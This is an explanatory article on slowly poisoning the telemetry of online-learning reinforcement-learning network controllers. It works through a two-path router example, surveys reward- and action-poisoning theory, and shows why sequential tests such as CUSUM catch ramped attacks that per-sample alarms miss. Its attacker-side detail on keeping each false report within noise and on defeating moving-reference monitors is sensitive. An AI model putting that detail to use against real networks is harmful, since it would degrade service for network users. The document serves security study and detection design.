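# Gradual Data Poisoning of Online-Learning Reinforcement-Learning Controllers in Networks, and Why Point-in-Time Detection Misses It

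## Online-learning network controllers and the data an attacker can reach

A network controller is software that decides how a network uses its capacity, such as which path a packet takes, which server answers a request, and how much of a radio channel each phone gets. Traditional controllers follow rules that engineers wrote. Newer designs learn their rules from telemetry, meaning network measurements of delay, loss, load and user experience. An online-learning controller keeps learning after deployment, so its rules change with live measurements. This lets it adapt to changes in traffic that nobody foresaw, but it also lets anyone who can bias the telemetry influence the rules it learns.

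Data poisoning corrupts the data a system learns from, so that what it learns is wrong. An attacker can do this in one large burst, or spread it over hours or weeks in steps so small that each measurement looks ordinary. A monitor that checks each measurement by itself may miss the slow version. How much this threatens a given network depends first on how its controller learns and who can alter the data.

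### A router that learns from delay

A reinforcement learner learns by trying actions and receiving scores. For example, a router may have two paths, A and B, to the same destination. The state is whatever the router can measure before it sends a packet, such as the length of its queues, and the action is the choice of path. Once the packet arrives, the router receives a single number, the reward, which it tries to maximise over the long run. Here the reward is the negative of the delay in milliseconds, so a packet that takes 20 milliseconds earns −20 and a slower one earns less. The policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state. The router gets a score only for the path it used and is never told which path was right. In supervised learning, every training example comes with its correct label, so results about poisoning in that setting do not automatically carry over to reinforcement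 learning.

In the simplest version the router ignores the state and keeps one number per path, Q, its estimate of the reward that path will bring. After each delivery it corrects the number for the path it used:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward just received and r − Q is the error in the estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error the router corrects in each update. Suppose Q for path A is −20 and a packet takes 30 ms, so r is −30. With α = 0.1 the estimate moves to −21, and with α = 0.5 it moves to −25.

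Applying the rule repeatedly makes Q a weighted average of past rewards, in which a reward from k updates ago has weight α(1 − α)^k. At α = 0.1 that weight halves about every seven updates, and at α = 0.01 about every 69. A low α smooths out noise but reacts slowly. If α instead shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of rewards so far, Q is the plain average of all rewards. The ten-thousandth reward then corrects only a ten-thousandth of the error, so Q barely changes. That suits a network whose delays never change. For changing conditions, designers commonly hold α constant so that the estimate keeps responding to recent data for as long as the controller runs. This also means an attacker who arrives in the third year can influence the estimate as much as one who was there in the first week.

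If the router always took the path with the higher Q, it would never detect an improvement in the other path. Reinforcement learners therefore explore, meaning they sometimes try an action with a lower estimated value. A common scheme picks an action at random with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.01 and two paths, about one packet in 200 takes the path with the lower estimate.

Boyan and Littman, in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, built an early learning router and found that exploration is expensive in a network. In their algorithm, Q-routing, each node x stores an estimate Qx(d, y) of the time a packet bound for destination d will need if it goes by way of neighbour y. When x hands a packet to y, y returns its own best estimate t of the time remaining. Node x adds the time q that the packet waited in its queue and the time s that it spent in transmission, and updates:

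ΔQx(d, y) = η(q + s + t − Qx(d, y))

This is the rule above with η in place of α (usually 0.5 in their experiments) and a delay in place of a reward, so lower is better. If the old estimate was 26 ms and the packet gives 2 + 3 + 15 = 20 ms, the new estimate is 23 ms. The term t lets a router learn from a packet before it reaches its destination. It also makes each router's estimates depend partly on its neighbours' estimates, so an error in one router's table can spread to others.

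In simulations on an irregular 36-node grid, Q-routing carried a heavier load than fixed shortest-path routing and recovered quickly when Boyan and Littman disconnected links. When a heavy load eased off, however, the routers adapted slowly and never returned to the shortest paths. Each router updated only the estimate for the neighbour it currently preferred, so a good path with an overly pessimistic estimate stayed unused and produced no measurements to correct it. This happened with honest data, but an overly pessimistic estimate planted by an attacker would persist for the same reason.

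Random exploration would correct such errors, but Boyan and Littman decided against it because misdirected packets lengthen the queues for other traffic. They tried having each router ask all its neighbours for estimates before every decision, which fixed the problem at low load but made traffic swing between two bottlenecks at high load. Designers of network learners therefore have a practical reason to keep exploration low, even though this leaves some estimates wrong.

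### Which controllers poisoning can reach

Most deployed reinforcement-learning systems no longer learn. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the usual practice "train-then-fix": developers train a policy, freeze it at deployment, and retrain it when its performance has degraded. AlphaGo and learned controllers for stratospheric balloons and tokamaks worked this way. The paper analyses two exceptions, neither of which controls a network: Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders, which from 2021 updated its estimates from the outcomes of live matches, and the code-completion tool Cursor Tab, whose developers collect user responses and ship a new model every 1.5 to 2 hours.

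Cursor's cycle shows that the difference between online learning and retraining is partly how often the policy is updated. The telecoms equipment maker Ericsson (2023) uses a strict definition of online reinforcement learning, in which the learner updates its policy with all the samples so far before it chooses the next action. A controller retrained at intervals takes in the same kind of data in batches. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) describes two kinds of retraining for radio access networks, the parts of mobile networks that connect phones to masts. Scheduled retraining runs periodically on recent data, while triggered retraining starts when a monitor detects a change in the inputs or in performance. According to the survey, no study of deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) for O-RAN, an open architecture for such networks,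 has compared the two approaches or demonstrated a complete pipeline from detecting a change to validating the new policy.

Designs can also mix the categories. *SEROA* (2026), a research system for radio networks that carry encrypted traffic, freezes its encoder, which turns raw traffic into features. It uses quality-of-experience feedback, a measure of how good the service is for the user, to keep updating the layer that classifies traffic and the networks that choose actions and estimate values. False feedback could shift those parts but not the encoder.

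A frozen policy is a decision rule learned before deployment and not updated afterwards. An attacker who feeds it a false load reading can make it send a packet down the wrong path, but the policy itself doesn't change, so the errors stop when the false readings stop. Researchers call this evasion. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, reserve "poisoning" for attacks that change what the learner learns. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction by phase, with poisoning during training and adversarial inputs during inference, when the trained model is in use. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also lists evasion and poisoning separately. According to the OECD's summary, it classifies attacks partly by the stage of a system's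 life at which they occur.

An online-learning controller trains while it operates. A false reading that misdirects one packet also enters the next update, so its effect lasts beyond that packet. An attacker can therefore poison the controller at any time during its service life. If a controller is instead retrained at intervals, poisoned records stay in a log until the next training run, so the operator can screen them first. If telemetry triggers the retraining, an attacker also has some influence over when it happens. An attacker can poison a frozen policy only through the data that developers used before deployment.

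### From a packet to an update

In the 1960s, callers could use a tone generator to make free long-distance calls because the telephone network carried its control signals on the same line as the voice. *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) uses that history to explain what changes when a network learns from its traffic. Internet routing has mostly kept control messages separate from user packets, so an attacker had to gain access to the control system to influence a router. A controller that acts on measured traffic removes much of that separation, because anyone who can send packets supplies some of its input.

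Meier and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with a compromised host can change whatever that machine sends or receives and can inject new traffic from it. An on-path attacker has intercepted one or more links and can record, modify, drop, delay or inject traffic there, but cannot break encryption. An insider with operator rights can do all of this anywhere in the network and can also change its configuration. Meier and colleagues assume that every attacker knows the system's code and parameter values and lacks only secrets such as cryptographic keys. Their analysis covers data-driven systems in general, many of which follow fixed rules rather than learn.

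| Step | Compromised host | Someone on the path | Insider with operator rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet or client report | Content and timing of its own packets; false reports in its own name | Delay, loss and unencrypted fields of packets on the intercepted link | Any packet or report in the network |
| Telemetry | Only the samples that its own traffic contributes | Delay and loss measured across that link; unprotected telemetry messages that cross it | Stored records, collectors and sampling settings |
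| Reward | Indirectly, through biased telemetry | Indirectly, through biased telemetry | The formula itself, such as the weight of loss against delay |
| Update | Indirectly: the direction in which Q moves | Indirectly: the direction in which Q moves | α, the exploration rate and the stored Q values |

As the lower rows show, only the insider can edit the reward formula or the learning rate. Meier and colleagues point out that changing an algorithm takes operator rights, but hosts and on-path attackers can change the values it stores. This distinction matters more for a learner than for a fixed rule. In the two-path router, the stored values are the Q estimates, which directly determine the policy, so an attacker can change the policy without changing the code.

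How much harm a single host can do depends on how the controller pools its data. A host that sends false reports harms only itself if each client's reports affect only that client. But when the controller decides for a whole group, false reports from some members can worsen service for the rest, as Meier and colleagues argue in one of their case studies.

Encryption reduces these openings but does not eliminate them. It stops an attacker on the path from rewriting a client's report, but the attacker can still delay the packets that the report describes, and the client will then accurately report that delay. Authentication verifies who sent a report but not whether it is true, so a compromised host can use its valid keys to send false reports. Wu and colleagues list the environment as a target of attack, along with observations, rewards, actions and policies. In a network, attacks on the environment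 would include deliberately causing real congestion. Measurements of that congestion are accurate, so a telemetry integrity check would not flag them.

Sun and colleagues formalize this loop. At iteration k, the learner acts with its current policy πk and collects a batch Ok of states, actions and rewards. It then computes the next policy as πk+1 = f(πk, Ok), where f is the learning algorithm. The attacker sees Ok and may alter its states, actions or rewards before the learner applies f. For the router, a false queue length corrupts the state, a log entry that names path A for a packet that took B corrupts the action, and a false delay corrupts the reward. Unlike an attacker who has the whole training set in advance, this attacker cannot see later batches, because they do not exist yet and their contents will depend on how the poisoned policy behaves.

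This model assumes a strong attacker who can see and change a full batch before the update. That is close to what an insider, or someone on an unprotected telemetry link, could do. A host that controls only its own reports can see and change much less, so applying results obtained under the stronger assumption to it requires further argument.

### Slow and sudden attacks, and two ways of looking for them

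Sun and colleagues cap both the total change an attacker can make within one iteration (the attack power ε, unrelated to the exploration rate) and the number of iterations the attacker may poison (the attack budget C). Gradual poisoning combines a small ε with a large C, spreading the corruption over many updates that are each too small to stand out. Sun and colleagues' own algorithm instead saves a scarce budget for the iterations at which the learner is most vulnerable.

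Suppose path A actually takes 20 ms and path B 25 ms, and an attacker inflates the reports on A by 0.1 ms on the first day, 0.2 ms on the second, and so on. After about fifty days, A's reported delay passes B's and the router begins to prefer B. The reports on A never change by more than 0.1 ms from one day to the next.

A sudden attack is a large corruption that begins at one moment. For example, reports on path A might jump from 20 to 80 ms. With α = 0.1, a single 80 ms report moves path A's Q from −20 to −26, below path B's −25, and the router immediately switches to path B.

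Point-in-time detection tests each sample or short window independently of earlier ones. A common example is an alarm that goes off whenever a test packet takes longer than 50 ms. It catches the jump to 80 ms immediately but misses the fifty days of gradual poisoning, because the reported delays never pass 25 ms before the router switches routes.

Sequential detection tests evidence accumulated over many samples, so it can detect a gradual change even when no single sample is unusual. An operator could keep a running total of how far each day's reported delay on path A exceeds 20 ms. In the example, the total reaches 21 ms on the twentieth day, a month before the router switches. Because real delays vary, days without poisoning also add to the total, and the operator has to set the alarm threshold above the total that normal variation would produce.

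Both kinds of test compare new data with a reference, which is a record of normal behaviour. The running total uses a fixed reference of 20 ms. A moving reference follows recent data, which avoids false alarms when traffic changes without an attack. But if the monitor compares each day only with the day before, the daily excess stays at 0.1 ms, and the running total has reached only 5 ms when the router switches to path B.

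## Theory of the attack: how small biases add up in a learner

In the fifty-day attack, the reported delay on path A rose by 0.1 ms a day until it passed path B's. This example leaves out the noise in real delays and how the router learns. A learner that corrects only a fraction of each error lags behind the reports it receives, which affects how long a gradual attack takes and how far each false report lies from the router's estimate.

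### The two-path router, sample by sample

Path A again takes 20 ms on average and path B 25 ms, but individual delays now scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 ms. The learning rate α is 0.1. Delays are easier to handle here than negative rewards, so let D, which is Q with the sign reversed, be the router's estimate of the delay on A. For a reported delay x, the update rule becomes

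D ← D + α(x − D)

D starts at 20, and the router moves its traffic to B once D exceeds 25.

In a sudden attack that adds 10 ms to every report on A, the average report is 30 ms. Each update closes a tenth of the distance between D and 30, so after n samples the expected estimate is

D = 20 + 10(1 − 0.9^n)

D passes 25 when 0.9^n drops below 0.5. Since ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 is about 6.6, the router switches after 7 samples, when D is 25.2. The first false report is 10 ms above the estimate, or ten standard deviations of the noise.

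In a gradual attack, the bias grows by c = 0.005 ms with each sample, so the nth report carries a bias of cn. If e(n) is the expected amount by which D exceeds 20, the update gives

e(n) = (1 − α)e(n − 1) + αcn

After a few dozen samples, the estimate rises as fast as the bias but stays a fixed amount L below it. Substituting e(n) = cn − L gives L = c(1 − α)/α = 0.045 ms. The router switches when cn − 0.045 = 5, which happens at n = 1,009. Just before each update, the new report exceeds the old estimate by an average of c + L = c/α = 0.05 ms, a twentieth of the noise. The average excess is the same for the last report before the switch, even though that report contains 5 ms of false delay.

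Each update moves D by α times the deviation x − D, so raising D by 5 ms takes deviations that add up to 5/α = 50 ms, however the attacker spaces them. The sudden attack applies this total over 7 samples, and the gradual attack over about a thousand.

Noise makes D fluctuate around its expected value with a standard deviation of √(α/(2 − α)) = 0.23 ms, so the time at which D reaches 25 varies. An estimate two standard deviations too high reaches 25 about 90 samples early.

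A lower learning rate protects against the sudden attack much more than against the gradual one. At α = 0.01 the sudden attack needs 69 samples instead of 7, but the gradual attack needs 1,099 instead of 1,009. The lower rate also raises the average deviation of each gradual report to 0.5 ms. Whether that helps detection depends on what the monitor compares each report with.

The gradual attack must add more false delay in total before the switch than the sudden one, about 2,550 ms compared with 70 ms.

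### Three routes to lasting harm

**A steady share of false reports.** Suppose an attacker controls a share p of the reports on A and adds b ms to each. The average report is then 20 + pb ms, and the expected estimate settles at that value. With p = 0.3 and b = 10, it settles at 23 ms and stays there however long the attack lasts. The total error stays bounded in this kind of learner because old errors fade as new ones enter. To make the router switch for good, pb has to exceed 5, which the attacker could achieve by adding 10 ms to 60% of the reports.

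A smaller share can still cause a switch by chance. Starting from 23 ms, four false reports of 30 ms in a row raise D to 25.4 ms. At a 30% share, the probability that any four consecutive reports are all false is about 0.8%, so a busy router will soon receive such a run.

If the attacker keeps raising the bias, the estimate follows it without limit. Only something outside the update rule, such as a check that rejects implausible delays, can limit the estimate.

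The ramp also stays inconspicuous only if the attacker controls nearly all the reports on A. If the attacker controls 30% of them, the honest reports hold the estimate down, and the attacker has to raise the bias to almost 17 ms before D reaches 25. By then each false report is nearly 12 ms above the estimate. A single compromised host among many faces this problem, but an attacker on the path can avoid it by delaying every packet that crosses the path.

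**Lost exploration.** Suppose the attacker stops after driving D to 30 ms, which is 10 ms too high. By the same arithmetic as before, 7 clean samples would bring D back below 25 ms. But the router now sends its traffic over B and measures A only when it explores. If it picks a path at random for 5% of its decisions, it picks A in half of those, or one decision in 40, so 7 clean samples take about 280 decisions. With 1% random picks, they take about 1,400.

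A gradual attacker gains less from this. The ramp leaves D barely above 25 ms, so a single clean sample of 20 ms brings it back down. Pushing D to 30 ms would take another thousand samples of A, or about 40,000 decisions, because the controller now samples A in only one of every 40. In this example, gradual poisoning does harm mainly while the false reports continue.

### Total cost against bandit learners

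Once the router has abandoned A, the attacker needs to falsify only the occasional exploratory sample to keep it from returning. The best-known bounds on how much an attacker must falsify depend on this effect. They apply to the multi-armed bandit, a stateless learner that repeatedly chooses among several actions, called arms, whose average rewards it does not know. The two-path router is a bandit with two arms.

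*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker between the learner and its environment. The attacker sees which arm the learner chose and what reward it earned, then changes the reward by any amount before the learner receives it. It knows the learner's algorithm and the noise level but not the average rewards. The attacker wants the learner to choose one inferior arm in all but a vanishing fraction of T rounds, and its effort is measured by the total size of the changes.

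The attack lowers the rewards of the other arms and leaves the target alone. Raising the target's reward would also work, but the attacker would have to change rewards in almost every round, since the learner would choose the target almost every time. Lowering the others by a constant amount works only if that amount exceeds the largest gap between another arm's average reward and the target's. For the router, this means adding more than 5 ms to A. Since the attacker doesn't know the gap, Jun and colleagues designed an attack that uses running averages. Each time the learner tries a non-target arm, the attacker changes the reward just enough to keep that arm's average a safe margin below the target's.

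An ε-greedy learner explores at random, like the two-path router. If its exploration probability ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round number, the attack's total cost provably grows no faster than the sum of the gaps times log T, plus a smaller noise term. In a two-arm simulation, the learner chose the inferior arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it.

They proved a similar logarithmic bound for UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm that does not explore at random. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, larger for arms it has tried less often, and picks the arm with the highest total. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) reduced the total change to rewards needed to attack UCB to the order of √(log T) and showed that no attack can do much better. Zuo also proved that an attack on ε-greedy with shrinking exploration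 must change rewards by a total of at least the order of the gap times log T, so the earlier attack was already close to the smallest possible.

The amount of false delay the attacker needs depends heavily on whether the router explores less over time. Over a million decisions, a router that explores with probability 1/t makes about 14 random picks, and about 7 of them fall on A. The attacker adds just over 5 ms to each of those, so keeping the router on B takes about 36 ms of false delay in total. A router that always explores 5% of the time sends 25,000 exploratory packets down A, and the attacker needs 125,000 ms. The general bound by Jun and colleagues grows with the sum of the exploration probabilities, so it grows in proportion to time when exploration is constant. Network controllers have to track changing conditions, which is a reason to keep exploring at a constant rate, and the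 logarithmic result does not cover controllers that do.

These bounds also offer little support for gradual attacks in particular. They come from minimising the total change, with no limit on any single change, and the attacks that achieve them start with large changes. In the UCB simulations, a burst of changes near the beginning lowered the better arm's average so much that the learner hardly tried it again. The gradual attack on the two-path router uses 36 times as much total change as the sudden one.

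### Poisoning as a control problem

An attacker may care about more than the total change, and Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave a general way to express such trade-offs. They treat the victim's model as a machine that the attacker steers. At step t the model is θ(t), the environment produces a data point z(t), and the attacker replaces it with a(t). The victim then updates:

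θ(t + 1) = f(θ(t), a(t))

The attacker pays a running cost at each step:

g = λ · (distance from the attacker's goal) + (size of the change from z to a)

The weight λ sets how much the attacker values reaching the goal relative to keeping the changes small. The attacker chooses changes to minimise the expected sum of these costs, with later costs discounted by a factor γ per step. For the router, θ is D, the goal might be to hold D at 26 ms, and the size of the change is the false delay added to a report. Because future data are random, this is a stochastic optimal control problem, like steering a vehicle through gusts of wind.

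The attacker in this model knows the update rule f, the starting model and all past data, but not the future data or the distribution they come from. One of the attacks deals with this by replanning at every step. It estimates the distribution from past data, simulates a possible future, works out the best sequence of changes, and applies only the first.

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard compared this planner with a clairvoyant attacker who knew the whole data stream from the start. The victim in their synthetic test was a clustering algorithm whose two cluster centres would normally move towards −1 and +1, and the attacker wanted them at −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's objective, where lower is better, totalled 3,643 with no attack, 1,265 for the planner and 1,256 for the clairvoyant attacker. A greedy attacker, who minimised the objective at each step without looking ahead, reached 3,372.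 Ten further tests used real data, with clustering and logistic regression as victims. The planner could look 80 steps ahead in seven of these tests, and it matched the clairvoyant attacker in all seven.

They also proved that the planner's disadvantage is at most γCδ/(1 − γ)², where C is the largest possible cost of one step and δ measures the error in the estimated distribution. At γ = 0.99, which they used in their experiments, this bound exceeds the largest possible total cost, C/(1 − γ), unless δ is below about 0.01. The evidence that an attacker does nearly as well without knowing the future therefore comes mainly from the experiments, none of which attacked a reinforcement learner.

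The greedy attacker made only slight changes to each data point, and they failed to move the model to its target. The planner made large changes early, then small ones to hold the model in place, because its objective penalizes every step the model spends away from the target but does not penalize being conspicuous. If the objective instead penalized the squared deviation of each report from the router's estimate, and the attacker had a fixed number of samples, the best plan would be a steady ramp. The deviations must add up to 50 ms under any plan, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal.

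The best timing also depends on when the attacker needs the model to be wrong. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, distinguished a semi-online setting, where only the model at the end of the stream matters, from a fully online one, where the attacker's gain adds up over every intermediate model. A network controller continually acts on its current estimates, so it belongs to the fully online setting. The attacker in the paper knows the entire stream in advance, including its order, and can alter up to K examples, each within a fixed range. The attacks were on linear classifiers, which are supervised learners.

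With a constant or slowly shrinking learning rate, the most effective changes came near the end of the stream in the semi-online setting but tended to come near the beginning in the fully online setting. In the two-path router with α = 0.1, only 0.05% of a false report's bias remains in D after 50 further updates, which is why late changes matter when only the final model counts. The most effective attack overall in the fully online setting altered a block of early examples, then reinforced the effect with further changes at regular intervals.

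Learners whose learning rate shrank quickly were more vulnerable than the others, probably because their models depended heavily on a few early examples. A controller with a constant learning rate gradually forgets its early examples.

An attacker may have all the data at once when a controller retrains from stored logs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021) describes an attack by Ma and colleagues on such a reinforcement learner. The attacker knew the learner's algorithm and slightly altered each reward in its training set, so that the learned policy drove a simulated vehicle to a location the attacker had chosen. This attack is closer to gradual poisoning than the bandit attacks are, since many small changes act together, but the attacker could optimise them jointly before training began.

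### When an attacker with limited reach must fail

Limiting an attacker to changing each reward by at most Δ can make an attack impossible. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) proved this for Q-learning in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps an estimate Q, for every pair of state and action, of the immediate reward plus future rewards discounted by γ per step.

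By the first theorem, every estimate stays within Δ/(1 − γ) of its correct value in the long run, because a bias of Δ at every step adds up to Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …). With γ = 0.9, a persistent bias of 1 ms can therefore shift an estimate by 10 ms. Biases don't add up this way in the two-path router, because its estimates cover only one packet's delay.

Let G be the smallest gap, over all states, between the Q values of the best action and the runner-up. If Δ is below (1 − γ)G/2, the learner eventually settles on the correct policy whatever the attacker does. Let H be the largest gap the attacker has to overcome to make the target actions look best. If Δ is above (1 + γ)H/2, some attack can make the learner follow the target policy in all but a finite number of steps.

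For the two-path router, γ is 0 and both gaps are 5 ms, so both thresholds are 2.5 ms. An attacker who can add more than 2.5 ms to A and subtract the same amount from B will succeed, and one with a lower cap will fail. An attacker who can alter only A needs more than 5 ms. The thresholds differ when decisions affect later states. With γ = 0.9 and gaps of 5 ms, they are 0.25 and 4.75 ms, and the two theorems do not settle whether an attacker with a cap between those values will succeed.

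Zhang, Ma and colleagues also compared attacks that adapt to the learner's current Q table with attacks that don't. Their upper bound on the time a non-adaptive attack needs grows exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attack can lead the learner to one target state after another, and if there are few target states, the time it needs grows only polynomially. On a chain of five states, the learner was off the target policy for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps under a non-adaptive attack with a cap of 0.2, and for about 30 steps under an adaptive attack with a cap of 1. But with a cap of 0.1, the best adaptive attacks were no better than the non-adaptive ones, so the speed depended on large changes as well as on knowledge of the learner.

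The thresholds suggest that large gaps between good and bad actions protect a learner. In routing, the gap also roughly equals the harm done when the learner picks the worse path. An attacker can easily make the learner prefer the slower of two paths with nearly equal delays, but this adds little delay to each packet unless the diverted traffic overloads the slower path.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way a learner represents its choices can also protect it. The paper covers linear MDPs, decision problems in which rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are linear functions of known features. An attack counts as feasible if its total tampering with rewards grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. The test for feasibility is an optimisation problem that determines whether the attacker can find rewards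 that make the target policy strictly best while leaving the rewards of the target actions unchanged. If such rewards exist, an attack within the tampering limit exists against any learner whose average loss shrinks to zero. If not, at least one standard learning algorithm resists every attack within that limit.

Suppose the router instead predicts delay as w times the number of links, with 4 links on A and 5 on B, and keeps no separate estimate for each path. The true value of w is 5, which gives 20 ms for A and 25 ms for B. If an attacker raises the reports on A to 26 ms, the router raises w to 6.5 and predicts 32.5 ms for B, so it stays on A. The attacker cannot make B look better than A without changing B's own reports, so the problem fails the test.

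The same test gives the upper threshold of Zhang, Ma and colleagues as a special case. It also predicted most outcomes when Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried attacks on learned linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. They caution that there may be no guarantee for the original, non-linear tasks.

Some attackers can alter the learner's actions but not its rewards. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) studies an attacker who replaces the learner's action before it reaches the environment, so the learner credits the outcome to the action it chose instead of the one carried out. In a network, the attacker would divert a packet after the router had chosen its path. The attack leaves target actions alone and replaces others with the worst available action, so it needs an action worse than the target. With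 only paths A and B, it cannot make B look best. If there is also a path C that takes 40 ms, the attacker can send A's packets over C, so that A appears to take 40 ms. Liu and Lai proved that the attack can work even without prior knowledge of the environment or the algorithm, while altering a share of actions that shrinks toward zero over time.

### Which assumptions fail in a network

| Result | Attacker knows | Attacker can change | What fails in a network |
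|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues; Zuo (bandits) | Algorithm, noise level, all past choices and rewards | Any reward, by any amount | Fixed average rewards; shrinking exploration in the ε-greedy results; unlimited changes |
| Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (general online learners) | Update rule, current model, past data | Every data point | Data drawn from one fixed distribution, whatever the learner does |
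| Wang and Chaudhuri (linear classifiers) | The whole stream, including the future | Up to K examples, within a fixed range | Knowledge of future data |
| Zhang, Ma and colleagues (Q-learning) | Environment, algorithm, current Q table | Every reward, by at most Δ | A known and unchanging environment; learning rates that shrink towards zero |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (linear MDPs) | Environment, in the main theorem | Any reward | Exactly linear rewards and transitions; an unchanging environment |
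| Liu and Lai (reinforcement learners) | States, actions and rewards as they occur | Any action | Control over forwarding; an unchanging environment |

Some of these failures favour the attacker. Real delays change with the time of day, so the gap between two paths does too. If evening traffic raises the true delay on A to 24 ms while B stays at 25 ms, a ramp of 0.005 ms per sample needs about 209 samples instead of 1,009, so an attacker who can wait until then has an easier task than the theorems assume.

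Congestion can work against the attacker. When the router moves its traffic to B, the queues there grow and B's true delay rises. If B then takes 27 ms, the poisoned estimate of 25.2 ms for A is no longer high enough to keep traffic on B, and the router switches back to A. The attacker would have to raise the bias further or accept a router that alternates between the paths. A model can capture this only if its state includes the load, and the bandit results assume a setting without state.

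The impossibility result for Q-learning assumes learning rates that shrink towards zero, so it does not strictly cover a controller with a constant α. Little changes for the two-path router, because the expected estimate is a weighted average of the reports and a bias of at most Δ still cannot move it by more than Δ. But the estimate never stops fluctuating, and when the attacker leaves only a small gap, noise alone will sometimes push the estimate across it.

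An attacker's ignorance of the controller may protect it less than the table suggests. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* presents an attack on a sequence of learners by someone who starts with no knowledge of the environment or the algorithm and sees only the learners' actions. The attack is proven to perform nearly as well as the best attacks with full knowledge. In a network, an attacker on a link can often see a router's actions by watching which way it sends its packets.

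Write access is harder to get. The reward attacks in the table assume the attacker can alter any sample after seeing it. An attacker on path A can only add delay there, so they can make A look worse than it is but not better. A compromised host that supplies 5% of the samples on A has to add more than 100 ms to each of them to push A's average past B's.

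## Theory of detection: what single-sample tests miss and sequential tests catch

The gradual attack makes the router switch to path B at about sample 1,009. At that point, the reports on path A include 5 ms of false delay but exceed the router's estimate by only 0.05 ms on average. Whether a monitor detects the attack depends on the baseline it compares reports with and on whether it also uses earlier reports.

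### Four monitors on one ramp

A common point-in-time test flags any sample more than three standard deviations from the reference. If the noise is normally distributed, the test wrongly flags 0.27% of honest samples. That is about one false alarm every 370 samples, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the software vendor SigmaXL.

If the monitor uses the router's estimate D as its reference, the reference moves with the attack, because D follows the false reports. An average deviation of 0.05 ms then raises the share of flagged samples only from 0.270% to 0.273%. The operator sees two or three alarms before the switch, about as many as honest data would produce. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) calls attacks "hidden" if they raise alarms at the detector's ordinary false-alarm rate. An attack that raised no alarms could be more conspicuous,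 because an operator might notice that the usual false alarms had stopped.

Now suppose the monitor keeps 20 ms as its reference throughout. It flags reports above 23 ms, and more of them exceed that limit as the bias grows. By sample 400, when the bias is 2 ms, the monitor has raised about 17 alarms, whereas unpoisoned data would have produced one. At sample 600 the bias reaches 3 ms and the monitor flags half of all reports. The router does not switch until sample 1,000, so a test with no memory detects this attack well before the switch.

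The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds memory. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero, and updates it after each report x:

S ← max(0, S + (x − 20) − k)

The test subtracts the allowance k from each sample's excess so that ordinary noise does not build up. When S passes a threshold h, the test raises an alarm and restarts from zero. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5, measured in standard deviations of the noise; here, one standard deviation is one millisecond. On unpoisoned data, these settings give one false alarm about every 930 samples.

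If noise is ignored, S stays at zero for the first 100 samples of the ramp, while the bias is no larger than the allowance. It then grows and passes 5 at sample 145, when the bias is 0.73 ms. Noise tends to make the alarm earlier, because chance rises add to S but chance falls cannot take it below zero. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024), an R package, computes the average time to an alarm when the mean drifts. One alarm might be false, but after the restart S passes 5 again within 19 samples, and the gaps between alarms keep shrinking.

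If CUSUM uses D as its reference instead, the reports exceed D by 0.05 ms on average, but the allowance subtracts 0.5 ms for each report. S therefore keeps returning to zero, and the test misses the attack even though it accumulates deviations across reports.

The monitors therefore fail for two separate reasons. Their reference moves with the attack, which defeats both tests here. A single sample can also provide too little evidence, which matters when the attacker needs only a small bias. If path B took 21 ms instead of 25, for example, a lasting bias just above 1 ms would make the router switch. At that bias, a three-standard-deviation test against a fixed 20 ms reference would flag only one report in 44, while CUSUM would raise an alarm after about ten reports.

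An operator could also notice that alarms had become more frequent than one in 370, but counting alarms over time is a simple form of sequential detection. So point-in-time detection misses gradual poisoning if the reference follows the data or if the harmful bias is small compared with the noise. Neither condition holds with a 5 ms gap and a fixed reference.

### How sequential tests weigh evidence

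A single slow packet cannot show whether path A has changed or a rare event has occurred. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) argues that any claim about a distribution needs several samples. Sequential tests differ mainly in how they combine those samples.

The classic method is Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Let p₀(x) be the probability density of a report x under normal conditions and p₁(x) its density under attack. The test adds up log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) over successive reports, so reports that fit an attack better raise the total and those that fit normal conditions better lower it. It declares an attack when the total reaches an upper limit and normal conditions when it reaches a lower one. Limits of about +4.6 and −4.6 keep the probability of either kind of error near 1%.

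This test assumes that all the data come from one condition or the other. A monitor usually watches a system that starts out normal and may change later. CUSUM handles that by restarting the total whenever it would fall below zero, so a long normal period cannot cancel out later evidence of an attack. If an attack raises the average delay by δ and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 ms, the log ratio is

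log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) = δ(x − 20 − δ/2)

Dividing by δ gives the CUSUM update above with k = δ/2. An allowance of 0.5 is therefore designed for a lasting shift of 1 ms, although it also works on a ramp that passes through that size. Designers often choose h and k so that the average time to an alarm is long when the process is on target and short after a shift, according to documentation from the statistics-software company SAS.

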